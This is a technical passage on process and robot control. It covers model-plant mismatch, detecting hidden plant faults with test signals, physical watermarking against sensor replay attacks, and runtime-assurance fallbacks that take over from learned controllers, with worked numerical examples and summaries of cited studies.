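A real mismatch between the model and the plant may not matter. With b at 0.3, the standard deviation of the temperature in the running example rises from 0.11 to 0.125 degrees, and a deviation of 2 degrees takes 30 minutes instead of 20 to fall below 0.1 degrees. Both changes would be acceptable in many plants. *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which the plant is unstable without control but the model is stable and responds about half as strongly to the input. With a suitable penalty added to the cost function, the controller still finds the optimal inputs for the real plant.

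The effect of a model error on tracking depends as much on the controller's design as on the size of the error. *Physics-Informed and Data-Driven Composite Disturbance Separation and Predictive Control* (2026) studies the stabilised mount of an airborne camera. Parameter errors of up to 30% raised one MPC design's tracking error by 15%, from 0.129 to 0.148 degrees. The same parameter errors raised another design's tracking error by 49% from a baseline of 0.210 degrees.

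In the running example, a plant that responds more strongly than its model predicts is more dangerous than one that responds more weakly. Suppose an MPC is set to remove the whole predicted deviation in one step. With b = 0.5 in its model, it applies u = −1.8·x. If the real b is only 0.3, each step still shrinks the deviation to 36% of its previous size. If the real b is 1.0, each step overshoots to 90% of the previous deviation on the other side, and the temperature swings back and forth for hours. Cleaning a fouled heat exchanger can cause this mismatch if the model has adapted to the dirty one.

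Engineers can monitor performance directly, but they can't tell from poor performance alone what caused it. *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection for Cross-directional Processes* (2021) applies the one-class method to a simulated paper machine with 74 actuators across the sheet. In that simulation, an index based on the variance of the output began to fall as soon as the noise changed, well before there was any mismatch. *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) compares the measured control cost with the cost the model implies, and calls for a new model when they differ significantly. In the running example, this would resemble the test on the temperature's variance, which takes less than a day. But a 15% rise in the noise's standard deviation would raise that variance just as much, even if the model were perfect.

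### Monitoring performance before changing the model

*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) combines performance monitoring with a choice of remedies. The paper's MPC uses a recurrent neural network as its model and controls a simulated district heating system. For each 12-hour window, the monitor computes the mean and variance of efficiency, cost, limit violations and heat demand. It then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of these eight numbers from 35 days of acceptable operation, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 15.51.

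If the distance stays too high for three days, reinforcement learning first retunes the controller's cost function and safety margins, leaving the network unchanged. The scheme trains a new network only if retuning fails. Mallick and colleagues tested three changes. In the first, the supply temperature was 1 °C lower than the controller requested. In the second, heat demand moved slightly outside the network's training range. Retuning restored acceptable performance in both cases by making the controller more cautious, which slightly reduced efficiency in the second. In the third, demand moved further outside the range, retuning failed, and a new network solved the problem.

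It makes sense to try the less disruptive remedy first, since identification may require large test signals or even a pause in operation. Three simulated cases are a small test, though. With Gaussian data, the threshold would give 5% false alarms if the baseline were very large, but about 11% with this one, because 35 days contain only 70 separate 12-hour windows. Waiting three days makes the higher rate less of a problem.

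The first case also shows that judging by performance alone can hide a problem in the plant. Mallick and colleagues suggest that unmodelled losses could cause such an offset. Retuning returns the monitor to normal but doesn't remove the losses, so every successful retuning gives engineers a reason to inspect the equipment.

### What carries over to neural networks

Engineers can correlate a neural-network model's residuals with the inputs, as they can with any other model's. But a nonlinear model may overstate a valve's effect at low load and understate it at high load, and the two correlations can cancel. Calculating the correlation separately for each load range avoids this. Errors that vary with load are also common with linear models. Tang (2025), in *Learning the Integral Quadratic Constraints on Plant-Model Mismatch*, argues that if a plant were nearly linear, its linear model would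 probably have been accurate already. Tang learns a limit on the size of the mismatch at each frequency, so that engineers can design a controller that tolerates it. Learning this limit requires deliberately varied inputs, and a simple simulated example used 500 test runs.

Autocovariance matching and plant-model ratios rely on linear equations, so with a neural network they can only work on a linear approximation around one operating point. To adapt the one-class method, engineers could compare the responses that newly trained networks predict for a few standard input changes, or fit a small linear model to the residuals in each window and monitor its coefficients. Comparing the networks' weights would be useless, because networks with very different weights can make the same predictions.

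If engineers trained a learned policy on a model, they can instead check that model against the plant. *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) trains and tests a chiller policy on the same model, so its results don't show how well the policy would perform if the plant differed from the model. The paper lists this mismatch as a practical challenge. Running the model alongside the real plant would show when the plant no longer behaves as the model did in training, much like the transition-model detectors described earlier.

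Continuous retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns only from recent data loses accuracy in conditions it has not encountered for months. The method in *Learning, fast and slow* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini, 2025) keeps the old networks and adds a new one when a control chart detects a new operating condition. It combines their predictions, giving most weight to the networks whose training inputs resemble the current ones, and uses a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, to correct the remaining error at every step. In simulations of an energy system, the method was more accurate than standard ways of adapting a model.

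The weighting suits seasonal changes, since summer and winter have different inputs, but it is less suitable for wear. If a pump loses capacity while load and weather stay in their usual ranges, current inputs still resemble those the old network was trained on, so that network keeps much of its weight. The fast correction may then hide the error. Engineers using such a scheme should monitor the residuals both before and after the correction.

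### Re-identify, retrain or stop

Equipment inspection should come before any change to the model, because a stuck valve or a faulty sensor needs repair. If the equipment is sound, the next step is to check whether the disturbance estimator is at fault, since retuning it requires no plant test. Pannocchia, Bottai and De Luca (2013), in *Application of a Method to Diagnose the Source of Performance Degradation*, do this in two steps. They first check whether the prediction errors are white noise, meaning that past errors don't help predict later ones. If the errors aren't white noise, they fit a model from the inputs to the prediction errors. Retuning the estimator is enough if past inputs don't help explain the errors; otherwise, the plant model needs replacing.

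On a simulated crude oil distillation unit with 14 inputs and 25 outputs, the test correctly indicated that the model needed replacing. Doing so cut the control cost by 80%, while retuning only the estimator cut it by 36%. Even with the new model, the prediction errors were hundreds of times over the limit for white noise, because a linear model can't fully describe a nonlinear plant. A whiteness test with its textbook threshold would therefore always raise an alarm. Comparing its result with the value recorded just after commissioning is more useful.

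When the plant model needs replacing, partial correlations can reduce the testing by showing which inputs to move. A neural network usually needs retraining as a whole, on data that include the new behaviour and enough of the old conditions to prevent forgetting. If the mismatch is small and performance is still acceptable, engineers can keep the model and repeat the check after the next few setpoint changes.

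A reversed response is the clearest reason to take the learned controller out of service before anyone knows the cause, followed by growing oscillations and repeated violations of a safety limit. Caution is also warranted after maintenance that may have strengthened the plant's response, such as cleaning a heat exchanger or replacing a worn valve, even if there has been no alarm. The controller can restart with smaller permitted moves until a few setpoint changes have confirmed the model.

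## Finding plant changes that normal operation hides

The tests on routine data in the previous section can miss a change completely. Suppose that in the running example a rises from 0.9 to 1.2 and b from 0.5 to 0.8. The policy still applies u = −x, so

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − 0.8·x(t) + noise = 0.4·x(t) + noise,

exactly as in the healthy plant. The temperatures, the inputs and the old model's residuals all have the same distribution as before, so no test on them can detect the change.

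The two plants behave differently when something other than the usual policy sets the input. The table shows how much of a deviation remains after one step.

| Input | Healthy plant | Changed plant |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, u = −x | 40% | 40% |
| Gentle fallback, u = −0.2·x | 80% | 104% |
| No control, u = 0 | 90% | 120% |

Without control, the typical deviation in the changed plant grows from 0.11 degrees to about 1.7 degrees after one hour and 15 degrees after two. Even the gentle fallback would slowly lose control of the temperature, so a precautionary handover could cause the failure.

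### When records from a running loop are enough

A plant is identifiable from a set of records if only one model of the chosen type fits them. Feedback can make a plant unidentifiable. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example of a simple process whose two parameters engineers can determine uniquely without feedback. Under feedback, the same kind of records determine only a combination of the process and the controller.

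Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, give a general condition for linear plants. In their model, the output depends on the last n_a outputs, on n_b past inputs after an extra delay of n_d steps, and on n_c past noise terms. The controller uses the current output, the n_ℓ outputs before it and its own last n_m inputs. With a constant setpoint and no test signal, the records are enough if

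γ = n_p + min(n_a − n_ℓ − n_d, n_b − n_m) < 0,

where n_p = min(n_c, max(n_a + n_m, n_b + n_ℓ + n_d)). Roughly, a longer delay (as on the paper machine in the previous section) or a more complex controller helps, while a more complex plant makes identification harder.

In the running example, n_a and n_b are 1 and everything else is 0, so γ = 1 and the condition fails. Two extra steps of delay would satisfy it, as would a controller that also used the two previous temperatures. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in this simple plant one extra step of delay or one previous temperature is enough. If disturbances may linger, n_c is at least 1 and γ rises to 2.

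Meeting the condition guarantees that the records will eventually distinguish the two plants, but this may take a long time. If the policy becomes u(t) = −0.95·x(t) − 0.05·x(t−1), for example, the condition is met, but the evidence takes roughly nine months to reach five standard errors.

Prior knowledge can replace some of the missing evidence. If engineers know that b is 0.5, they can work out from the records that a is 0.9. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) proves that knowing how the inputs act reduces the data needed to design a stabilising controller, and *Informativity and Identifiability for Identification of Networks of Dynamical Systems* (2026) finds a similar benefit from knowing one part of a network. Prior knowledge helps engineers commission a plant, but relying on it is risky when they are looking for wear.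 An engineer who still trusted b = 0.5 in the changed plant would conclude that a was still 0.9 and that nothing had happened.

### Dormant changes

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, define a dormant change formally. Let P₀(T) be the probability distribution of everything recorded up to time T if the plant is healthy and the present policy π₀ is in charge, and let P₁(T) be the distribution if one part has changed. The change is dormant under π₀ if

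P₀(T) = P₁(T)

for every T from the moment of the change until the plant gets a new task.

They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. A change is dormant if the policy never produces a combination of state and action for which the healthy and changed plants would respond differently. In the running example, the plants respond differently whenever u ≠ −x, but the policy always applies u = −x. With a seized standby pump, they respond differently whenever the controller commands that pump to run.

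Replacing or even retraining a learned controller can therefore expose an old fault in the plant. Engineers may then blame the new software, because the trouble began when they installed it.

### Adding a test signal

The remedy is excitation, which means varying the plant's inputs enough to make its response measurable. In the running example, let the controller flip a coin at each step and add d = +0.2 or −0.2 to its input, so that u = −x + d. The residual of the old model in the changed plant is then

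0.3·x + 0.3·u + noise = 0.3·d + noise.

In the healthy plant, the residual is only noise, so a line fitted to the residuals against d has a slope of about zero. After the change, the slope is 0.3. Its standard error after N steps is 0.1/(0.2·√N) = 0.5/√N, so the slope reaches five standard errors in about 70 steps, or six hours.

The signal also disturbs the temperature, doubling its variance in the healthy plant from 0.012 to 0.024. The variance doubles because half of d enters the temperature at every step, and 0.5·0.2 equals the standard deviation of the noise. The table shows how much signals of different sizes disturb the temperature and how long detection takes with each.

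| Test signal | Increase in temperature variance | Time to five standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 25% | 278 steps (23 hours) |
| ±0.2 | 100% | 69 steps (6 hours) |
| ±0.4 | 400% | 17 steps (1.5 hours) |

The added variance multiplied by the time is the same in every row, so engineers can choose a short, strong test or a long, weak one and get the same amount of evidence for the same total disturbance. A change half as large takes four times as long to detect at any given signal size.

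Doubling the variance raises the standard deviation only from 0.11 to 0.15 degrees, but this can greatly increase how often the temperature exceeds a limit. If the temperature must stay less than half a degree above the setpoint and the noise is Gaussian, the healthy plant would exceed the limit about once in four years without the signal and about once in 24 days with the signal always on. Running the signal for only six hours a week would avoid most of these violations, but a change could then go unnoticed for up to a week.

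Hu and colleagues prove that a bounded test signal with a limited set of values always makes the records sufficient if it is persistently exciting of an order above γ. A signal is persistently exciting of a given order if no fixed combination of that many successive values always cancels out. A constant offset has order 1, a single sine wave has order 2, and independent coin flips satisfy the requirement for any order.

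Their method also limits the disturbance. At each step, it updates its estimate of the plant and chooses the next signal value to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible while keeping the predicted effect on the output within the user's limits. If no value satisfies the limits, the signal stays at zero until the loop has settled. The updates matter because a signal that is safe for the healthy plant may be too strong for a changed one. In the running example, the ±0.2 signal can move the healthy plant's temperature by at most 0.17 degrees, but it can move the changed plant's temperature by 0.27 degrees.

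### Setpoint moves, scheduled tests and designed inputs

Setpoint moves add little disruption, since operators already make some of them. The earlier calculations assumed that the controller applies the correct steady input for each setpoint, in which case a move only makes x larger and the two plants still behave identically. But the correct steady input depends on a and b. To stay one degree above the old setpoint, the healthy plant needs 0.2 units of extra heating, whereas the changed plant, which drifts upwards by itself once it is warm, needs 0.25 units of cooling. If the controller added the 0.2 units of heating to its usual feedback, the changed plant would settle 1.6 degrees above the old setpoint instead of 1. The extra 0.6 degrees is more than five times the usual standard deviation, so it would be obvious within half an hour.

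Standby equipment needs scheduled tests. Suppose a standby pump fails on average once in five years, and the failure shows only when the pump is run. With monthly tests, and a repair after each failed test, the pump is out of order about 0.8% of the time. Weekly tests reduce this to 0.2%. Without tests, there is an 18% chance that the pump has failed by the end of the first year. The test has to resemble real use, because starting a pump for ten seconds doesn't show whether it can deliver full flow for a day.

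Active fault diagnosis chooses inputs that distinguish a healthy plant from one with specified faults. The software library *ZETA* (2025) includes a method that takes several possible plant models with bounded noise and finds an input sequence for which the models' ranges of possible outputs don't overlap. In the running example, suppose the noise never exceeds 0.3 degrees. A single push of just over 2 units then distinguishes the two plants in one step, because it moves the healthy plant's temperature by about 1 degree and the changed plant's by 1.6. The healthy plant's deviation falls below 0.1 degrees within another 15 minutes.

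Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, maximise the chance of detecting a fault instead of requiring certainty. They measure evidence by the noncentrality parameter, which is the sum over time of the squared shift that the fault causes in the residual, divided by the noise variance. With the ±0.2 signal, the shift is 0.06 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1, so each step adds (0.06/0.1)² = 0.36. After 70 steps the total is about 25, which corresponds to a shift of five standard errors.

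The simulation covered 16 seconds, or 800 samples, of a chain of six masses and springs under a vibrating load. One design replanned its input at every sample to gather as much evidence as possible by the end of the run. The table compares this design with passive monitoring when springs lost 0.5% of their stiffness. Thresholds allowed false alarms in 5% of runs.

| Fault | Start of fault | Detected by watching | Detected with designed input |
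|---|---|---|---|
| Three known springs, steady load | Sample 150 | 62% | 100% |
| Three known springs, steady load | Sample 400 | 36% | 99% |
| One unknown spring, drifting load | Sample 150 | 15% | 68% |
| One unknown spring, drifting load | Sample 400 | 10% | 37% |

Part of the gain comes from shaking the system harder, and the study did not compare the designed inputs with a random signal of equal power. Planning also helped, because a version that looked only one sample ahead, under the same power limit, caught 54% of the late faults in the known springs. For a 5% loss of stiffness, passive monitoring detected practically every fault, so designed inputs are mainly useful for small or hidden changes. The load shook these springs all the time, so they were not dormant.

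Dual control tests the plant during normal operation by choosing inputs partly for immediate performance and partly to learn how the plant responds. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) does this with a predictive controller whose objective includes both tracking the setpoint and identifying faults quickly. The same optimiser can respect safety limits, which most earlier methods for designing test inputs ignored because they planned the whole sequence in advance without feedback. The random exploration in BCOOLER, the chiller controller described earlier, has a similar purpose. Both methods, however, depend on limits calculated from a model, and the test is needed because that model may be wrong. The size of the test signal therefore still needs independent physical limits.

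### Hidden actuator faults in simulated robots

Nguyen and Huynh tested EG-MPT (Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport), a complete sequence of probing, repair and abstention. The main experiments use six simulated robots. At first, each robot uses only one of its actuators. In 80% of trials, one of the unused actuators then drops to 35% of its strength, with no visible effect. The robot later receives a new task that requires one of the unused actuators.

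EG-MPT works as follows:

1. Every five rounds, it may send a short pulse to one unused actuator. It picks the pulse expected to reduce the risk to future tasks most for its cost.
2. It subtracts the response predicted for a healthy robot from the measured response, which leaves a residual r. It also predicts how a standard fault would change the response, which gives a signature h. The score is the part of r that points in the direction of h, or ⟨r, h⟩/‖h‖.
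3. It sorts the score into one of five bins and updates the probability that each actuator is faulty.
4. If the bin is more likely with a fault than without one, it also uses the exact size of the response to estimate the remaining strength. This condition is the evidence gate.
5. After an alarm, it may run up to two more pulses to refine the estimate.
6. For each possible task, it strengthens the commands to the weak actuator and predicts the resulting performance. It uses the corrected policy if the average prediction minus three standard deviations is high enough, and otherwise abstains.

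The correction allows for uncertainty about how much strength an actuator has left. If the actuator is known to retain 35% of its strength, the right factor is 1/0.35, or 2.9. If 20% and 50% are equally likely, the factor that minimises the expected squared error is only 2.4.

Nguyen and Huynh compared EG-MPT with seven other ways of choosing pulses, all with the same physical budget. The table shows the share of hidden faults each method detected.

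| Robot | Unused actuators | EG-MPT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% |

The number of actuators explains much of this pattern. On average, only about five pulses fit between the fault and the new task, and each pulse tests one actuator. Five pulses can test at most 31% of Humanoid's unused actuators, so no choice of pulses could have detected most of its faults. A plant with dozens of valves has the same problem if its test schedule allows only a few tests before the next product change.

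Where EG-MPT clearly outperformed the other methods, it probably did so because of the score it uses. One of the other methods chose pulses by the same rule but detected only 29.5% of faults on Ant and 33% on HalfCheetah.

Methods that detected more faults did not always perform better. On Ant, the method that performed best on the new tasks detected only 6% of faults. On Hopper, EG-MPT and the best other method detected the same number of faults, but EG-MPT scored 0.994 on the new tasks against 0.892 (1 is perfect), presumably because it estimated the remaining strength better. Stronger pulses improved that estimate, but raising them above the standard size hardly improved performance.

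The abstention results are weaker. On two versions of a simulated two-legged walker, with faults of a severity not included in calibration, adding the evidence gate raised abstention from 15% to 64%. Certificate violations, in which performance fell below the certified minimum, decreased only from 29% to 27%, still well above the intended limit of 10%. The gate did make the strength estimates more accurate.

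Nguyen and Huynh also ran tests on small models of eleven other systems, including a heated building, a pump network and a distillation column. On these three, EG-MPT's corrections were the most accurate of the eight methods, but only narrowly. In the building, the corrected actuator's output was off by 38.1% on average, compared with 38.9% for the next best method. On all three, EG-MPT's uncertainty intervals contained the true value less often than those of six of the other seven methods, which is a serious weakness in a system that uses its uncertainty to decide when to abstain.

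The method also assumes that there is at most one fault and that the response grows fairly steadily with the fault's severity. The robot experiments started every pulse from a saved state, which engineers can't do with a reactor. The study is good evidence that targeted pulses find faults that passive monitoring can't, but its certificates aren't yet reliable enough to justify returning a plant to service.

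### Certifying a plan from scarce data

A controller must sometimes commit to a sequence of inputs before it sees the result of any of them. In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study when an approximate model and a few isolated measurements of the real system are enough to certify such a plan. Their certifier calculates a tube, the range of states the system might reach at each step. It approves the plan if the tube avoids every unsafe state, and otherwise abstains.

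If the plan enters a region without data, no deterministic certifier can guarantee a tube of finite width that is correct for every system consistent with the data, unless the model's error is limited away from the data. The proof constructs two systems that agree at every measured point. In the region without data, one pushes the next state up and the other pushes it down by the same amount. The certifier receives identical data from both, so its tube must contain both results. Because the push can be arbitrarily large, no finite width is always enough.

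The running example has this problem, since every plant with a − b = 0.4 fits its records. Switching the control off when x = 1 makes the next deviation a, which could be anything. If engineers know from the physics that a lies between 0.9 and 1.2, the tube is finite, but after an hour without control it stretches from 0.3 to 8.9 degrees. Huang and colleagues' second theorem covers this case, where limits on the model's error keep the tube's width finite but the plant's dynamics can still widen the tube.

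The certifier ForeReach requires the user to specify how quickly the model's error can change with each state and input (a Lipschitz bound). In the changed plant, the old model's error is 0.3·x + 0.3·u, which is zero at every recorded point. With the correct bound of 0.3 for both variables, and ignoring noise, ForeReach's method gives a range of 0.9 ± 0.3 for the first step without control. The true value, 1.2, is at the upper end of this range. With a bound of 0.1, the range would be 0.9 ± 0.1, which excludes the true value, and nothing in the records would show that the bound was too small.

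Huang and colleagues compared ForeReach with a simpler method that assumes the errors seen in the data apply everywhere. For a simulated moving point, the simpler method approved every plan that left the region with data, half of which were unsafe. ForeReach approved none of them, but it approved 99.8% of the safe plans that stayed near the data.

On a simulated car, more data made the simpler method worse. With 25 measurements, its tube contained 42% of the true paths outside the familiar region, but with 400 it contained only 4.5%. The extra measurements all came from the familiar region, so they narrowed the tube without adding information about other regions. The location of the measurements mattered more than their number. Moving the same 400 measurements to the regions a learned policy visits raised the share of the policy's safe plans that ForeReach approved from 70% to 97%.

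ForeReach is only as reliable as the bound it receives on how fast the error can change. In one test, the real error changed up to 32 times faster than the declared bound. The measurements were still consistent with the bound, and ForeReach approved a plan that hit an obstacle. Years of records from normal operation can't confirm such a bound for a plant. Engineers have to derive it from physics or test the plant near the operating conditions the plan will reach.

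### Replayed and falsified sensor data

An attacker can deliberately hide a change with a replay attack, which feeds the monitoring system old recordings of normal operation while the attacker interferes with the plant. In the running example, the controller calculates u = −x from the old temperatures. The replayed temperatures and the new commands are as consistent with each other as real ones, so the residual is ordinary noise. As with a dormant change, observation alone can't reveal the problem. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) notes that passive detection provably fails in such cases.

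Physical watermarking adds a small, secret random signal to the commands and checks whether the measurements respond to it. The ±0.2 test signal can do this if outsiders can't predict it. A replayed recording contains the response to old coin flips, so the residual becomes

0.5·d_old − 0.5·d_new + noise.

Its variance triples, and its link with the new coin flips reaches five standard errors in about 50 steps, or four hours. The same check would catch a faulty gateway that keeps sending old data, even with no attacker involved.

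A watermark degrades control performance as much as any other test signal of its size. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes periodic watermarking, which reduces this loss by running the signal only part of the time. The best watermark also depends on the plant's parameters, which engineers may not know. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) estimate these parameters during operation and prove that their watermark converges to the best one for a linear plant.

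*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark's strength, keeping it weak while the data look normal and strengthening it when suspicion rises. On a software emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, raising the watermark's maximum variance from 0.25 to 1 cut the average detection delay from about 16 samples to one. The watermark's energy use tripled and the loss of control performance rose by a factor of 2.7, though both remained small. In a test on a real electric motor, the estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples of the start of a replay. The motor responds quickly and has little noise, so detection would take far longer on a slow thermal plant.

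Some watermarking tests come with guarantees against other kinds of sensor falsification. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that, under certain conditions, falsifying sensors can go undetected only if the distortion they add has zero average power. The test would therefore eventually detect a permanent error of 2 degrees. But the average covers an unlimited time, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a short falsification that causes damage before the test has enough evidence. According to *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017), earlier tests with this guarantee covered only particular kinds of linear system, while tests for linear systems in general assumed a particular kind of attack.

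Watermarking fails if the attacker knows the signal and can imitate the plant's response to it. It is also insufficient when the attacker has compromised both the actuators and the sensors. For that case, *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* recommends a moving-target defence, in which the defender keeps changing some of the system's dynamics so that the attacker can't learn them.

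A failed watermark test also doesn't identify the cause. A weakened actuator responds too little to the signal, so it can fail the test even when every sensor is accurate. Operators can distinguish a weakened actuator from falsified sensor data by reading an independent instrument at the plant, outside the suspect network. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) stresses that watermarking only detects an attack, and that responding to it, such as by replacing a sensor or restarting the system, is a separate task. Until operators have found the cause, the fallback shouldn't rely on the suspect measurements.

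## Handing control to a fallback

A plant's state keeps changing whatever its controller does, so even leaving a valve where it is counts as an action. Abstaining from control therefore means choosing a different controller, which must handle whatever state the plant is in at the handover.

### What can take over

The simplest fallback is to hold the last input. This works while the plant is steady but can cause large errors in the middle of a correction. Suppose the temperature in the running example is 1 degree above the setpoint and the policy has just applied u = −1. If the input stays at −1, the temperature passes the setpoint within ten minutes, is 3.3 degrees below it after an hour and settles 5 degrees below it. Holding the average input of the past few hours, which is about zero here, would leave the temperature only 0.3 degrees above the setpoint after an hour.

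A conventional feedback controller used as a fallback keeps responding to the plant. It may be a set of rules or a PID controller, which sets its output from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Engineers understand these controllers and usually have years of records of their behavior. Such controllers tend to use more energy than a good learned policy, and they help only if their tuning still suits the plant.

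Extremum seeking, which adjusts settings and follows measured improvements, needs no model, so it can still work when the plant has changed in an unknown way. Saxena and Scheinker warn that with 22 magnets to adjust, it can be slow and may settle on a local optimum. Starting it from the policy's recommended settings, as they do, helps only if the policy is still roughly right. Because extremum seeking learns by trying settings, it is better suited to restoring efficiency than to holding a temperature below a hard limit.

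A safe shutdown is the best choice if the plant has a state it can stay in without control, but not every system has such a state. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that emergency braking may be unsafe for a car on a highway. A reactor can keep producing heat after its feed stops, so shutting it down requires working cooling.

Human operators can use information that no sensor provides, but they need time and may be unavailable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 that fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds after its student pilot passed out. Few plants change that fast, but an operator who is already dealing with several alarms may still respond too late.

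Sometimes a fallback only needs to replace the part that has failed. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes two fallbacks for an aircraft that taxis by camera. When a detector flags an image, one version takes the aircraft's position from GPS instead. The other has no second sensor, so it reduces speed with each flagged image until the images look safe again. A chiller controller could likewise switch to a second thermometer or make smaller adjustments.

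### Switching while recovery is still possible

Runtime assurance means monitoring an unverified controller and overriding it when necessary. Its best-known design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller with a simpler one that engineers trust. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new primary flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to give a learned controller authority only when its safety assumptions hold, without having to verify the controller itself.

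In the version by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, each step works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes an input.
2. A decision module predicts the state that this input would produce.
3. If the fallback could recover the plant from that state, the module applies the input.
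4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately. The previous input passed the same check, so recovery should still be possible from the present state.
5. The fallback stays in charge until the plant is close to its target again.

The check in step 3 needs a precise definition of recovery. Let S be the states within the plant's safety limits, E a target region around normal operation, and Λ the conditions that engineers consider possible, such as a range of loads. The recoverable set is

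R = {x₀ : under the fallback, x(t) stays in S and converges to E, for every condition in Λ}.

This set can be much smaller than S. Take the changed plant of the previous section, which diverges without feedback. Suppose its temperature may deviate by up to 6 degrees and its input must stay between −1 and 1. Under full cooling,

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − 0.8,

so the deviation shrinks only if it starts below 4 degrees. At 5 degrees the plant is still within its limit, but no controller can bring it back. If noise could add up to 0.3 degrees at every step, the boundary would fall to 2.5 degrees.

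Suppose the policy stops responding, leaving u = 0, when the deviation is 1 degree. Ignoring noise, the deviation is 3.6 degrees after 35 minutes and 4.3 after 40, so the fallback has to take over within 35 minutes. Even then, full cooling takes just over an hour to return the plant to its setpoint. If the policy mistakenly applies full heating instead, the deviation is 3.2 degrees after ten minutes and 4.6 after 15, so the fallback has only ten minutes to take over. An alarm at the 6-degree limit would come too late in both cases.

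The detector must be fast enough that its delay plus the handover time is shorter than the time the worst plausible command would take to drive the plant out of the recoverable set. If no detector is that fast, the plant has to operate further from the boundary of that set.

### When the recoverable set comes from a wrong model

Jäger and colleagues tested their design on a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. Calculating the recoverable sets took about 100 minutes for each fallback, but they did this in advance, so the check during operation took 0.03 milliseconds on average. They stored a separate set for each range of path curvature. At each step, the predicted state had to belong to the sets for all the curvatures the robot might encounter while recovering. A plant could do the same with ranges of cooling load, which would give the learned controller more freedom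 on a mild day.

A simulated fault reversed the main controller's steering. The table shows the robot's largest distance from the path for each number of 0.05-second steps the decision module looked ahead.

| Steps ahead | Simulation with the same equations | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | – | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
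| 15 | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Looking one step ahead was safe only when the simulator used the same equations as the recoverable set. Those equations left out effects such as wheel slip and actuator delay. Looking further ahead compensated for the omissions by triggering the fallback earlier, but only a 15-step lookahead kept the real robot within a metre in every configuration. That number came from experiments, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the real robot.

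The system could also use two fallbacks, starting with one that could recover from more states and then switching to a faster one. In simulation, adding the second fallback let the main controller stray slightly further before a handover. On the real robot, however, the only violations at ten steps occurred with two fallbacks, when the system switched directly to the faster one.

Verifying a fallback in advance may be too difficult for a complicated plant. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops this requirement and relies on checks during operation. Jäger and colleagues consider such heavy calculations risky for a robot with a 50-millisecond deadline, but a chiller that acts every five minutes has far more time for them.

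### Keeping a recovery path open

A Simplex switch needs to know the state of the plant, which is a problem if the failed component is the one that estimates it. Sinha and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with fallback-safe MPC. They first define a recovery set, in which the system stays safe using only the measurements that remain reliable. For an aircraft on a runway, this set contains the states in which it has stopped. At every step, the controller then makes two plans:

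- The normal plan pursues the task using the learned perception system.
- The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without using that system.

Both plans must start with the same input, so after applying it the controller can still follow the fallback plan if perception fails at the next step. The controller also triggers the fallback if it can't find such a pair of plans.

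In one simulation, a small drone had to cross a road, and its fallback was to land. The controller kept a landing site available on the near side and slowed the drone until it found a plan for reaching the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing site only after its vision had failed, landed on the road. These tests assumed a perfect failure detector.

The aircraft test used a realistic detector. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings guided a simulated aircraft at other times of day and in rain and snow. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the detector on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With a risk tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in the test, and it would have done so in over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped. There were almost no false alarms, even at a tolerance of 5%.

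This is strong evidence for planning the fallback in advance, at least when perception fails. The method relies on the equations of motion still being correct, so it protects much less against a worn actuator, which could make the fallback plan itself wrong. For a chiller plant, the same principle would mean keeping enough spare capacity for the rule-based controller to take over at any moment, which would use some extra energy.

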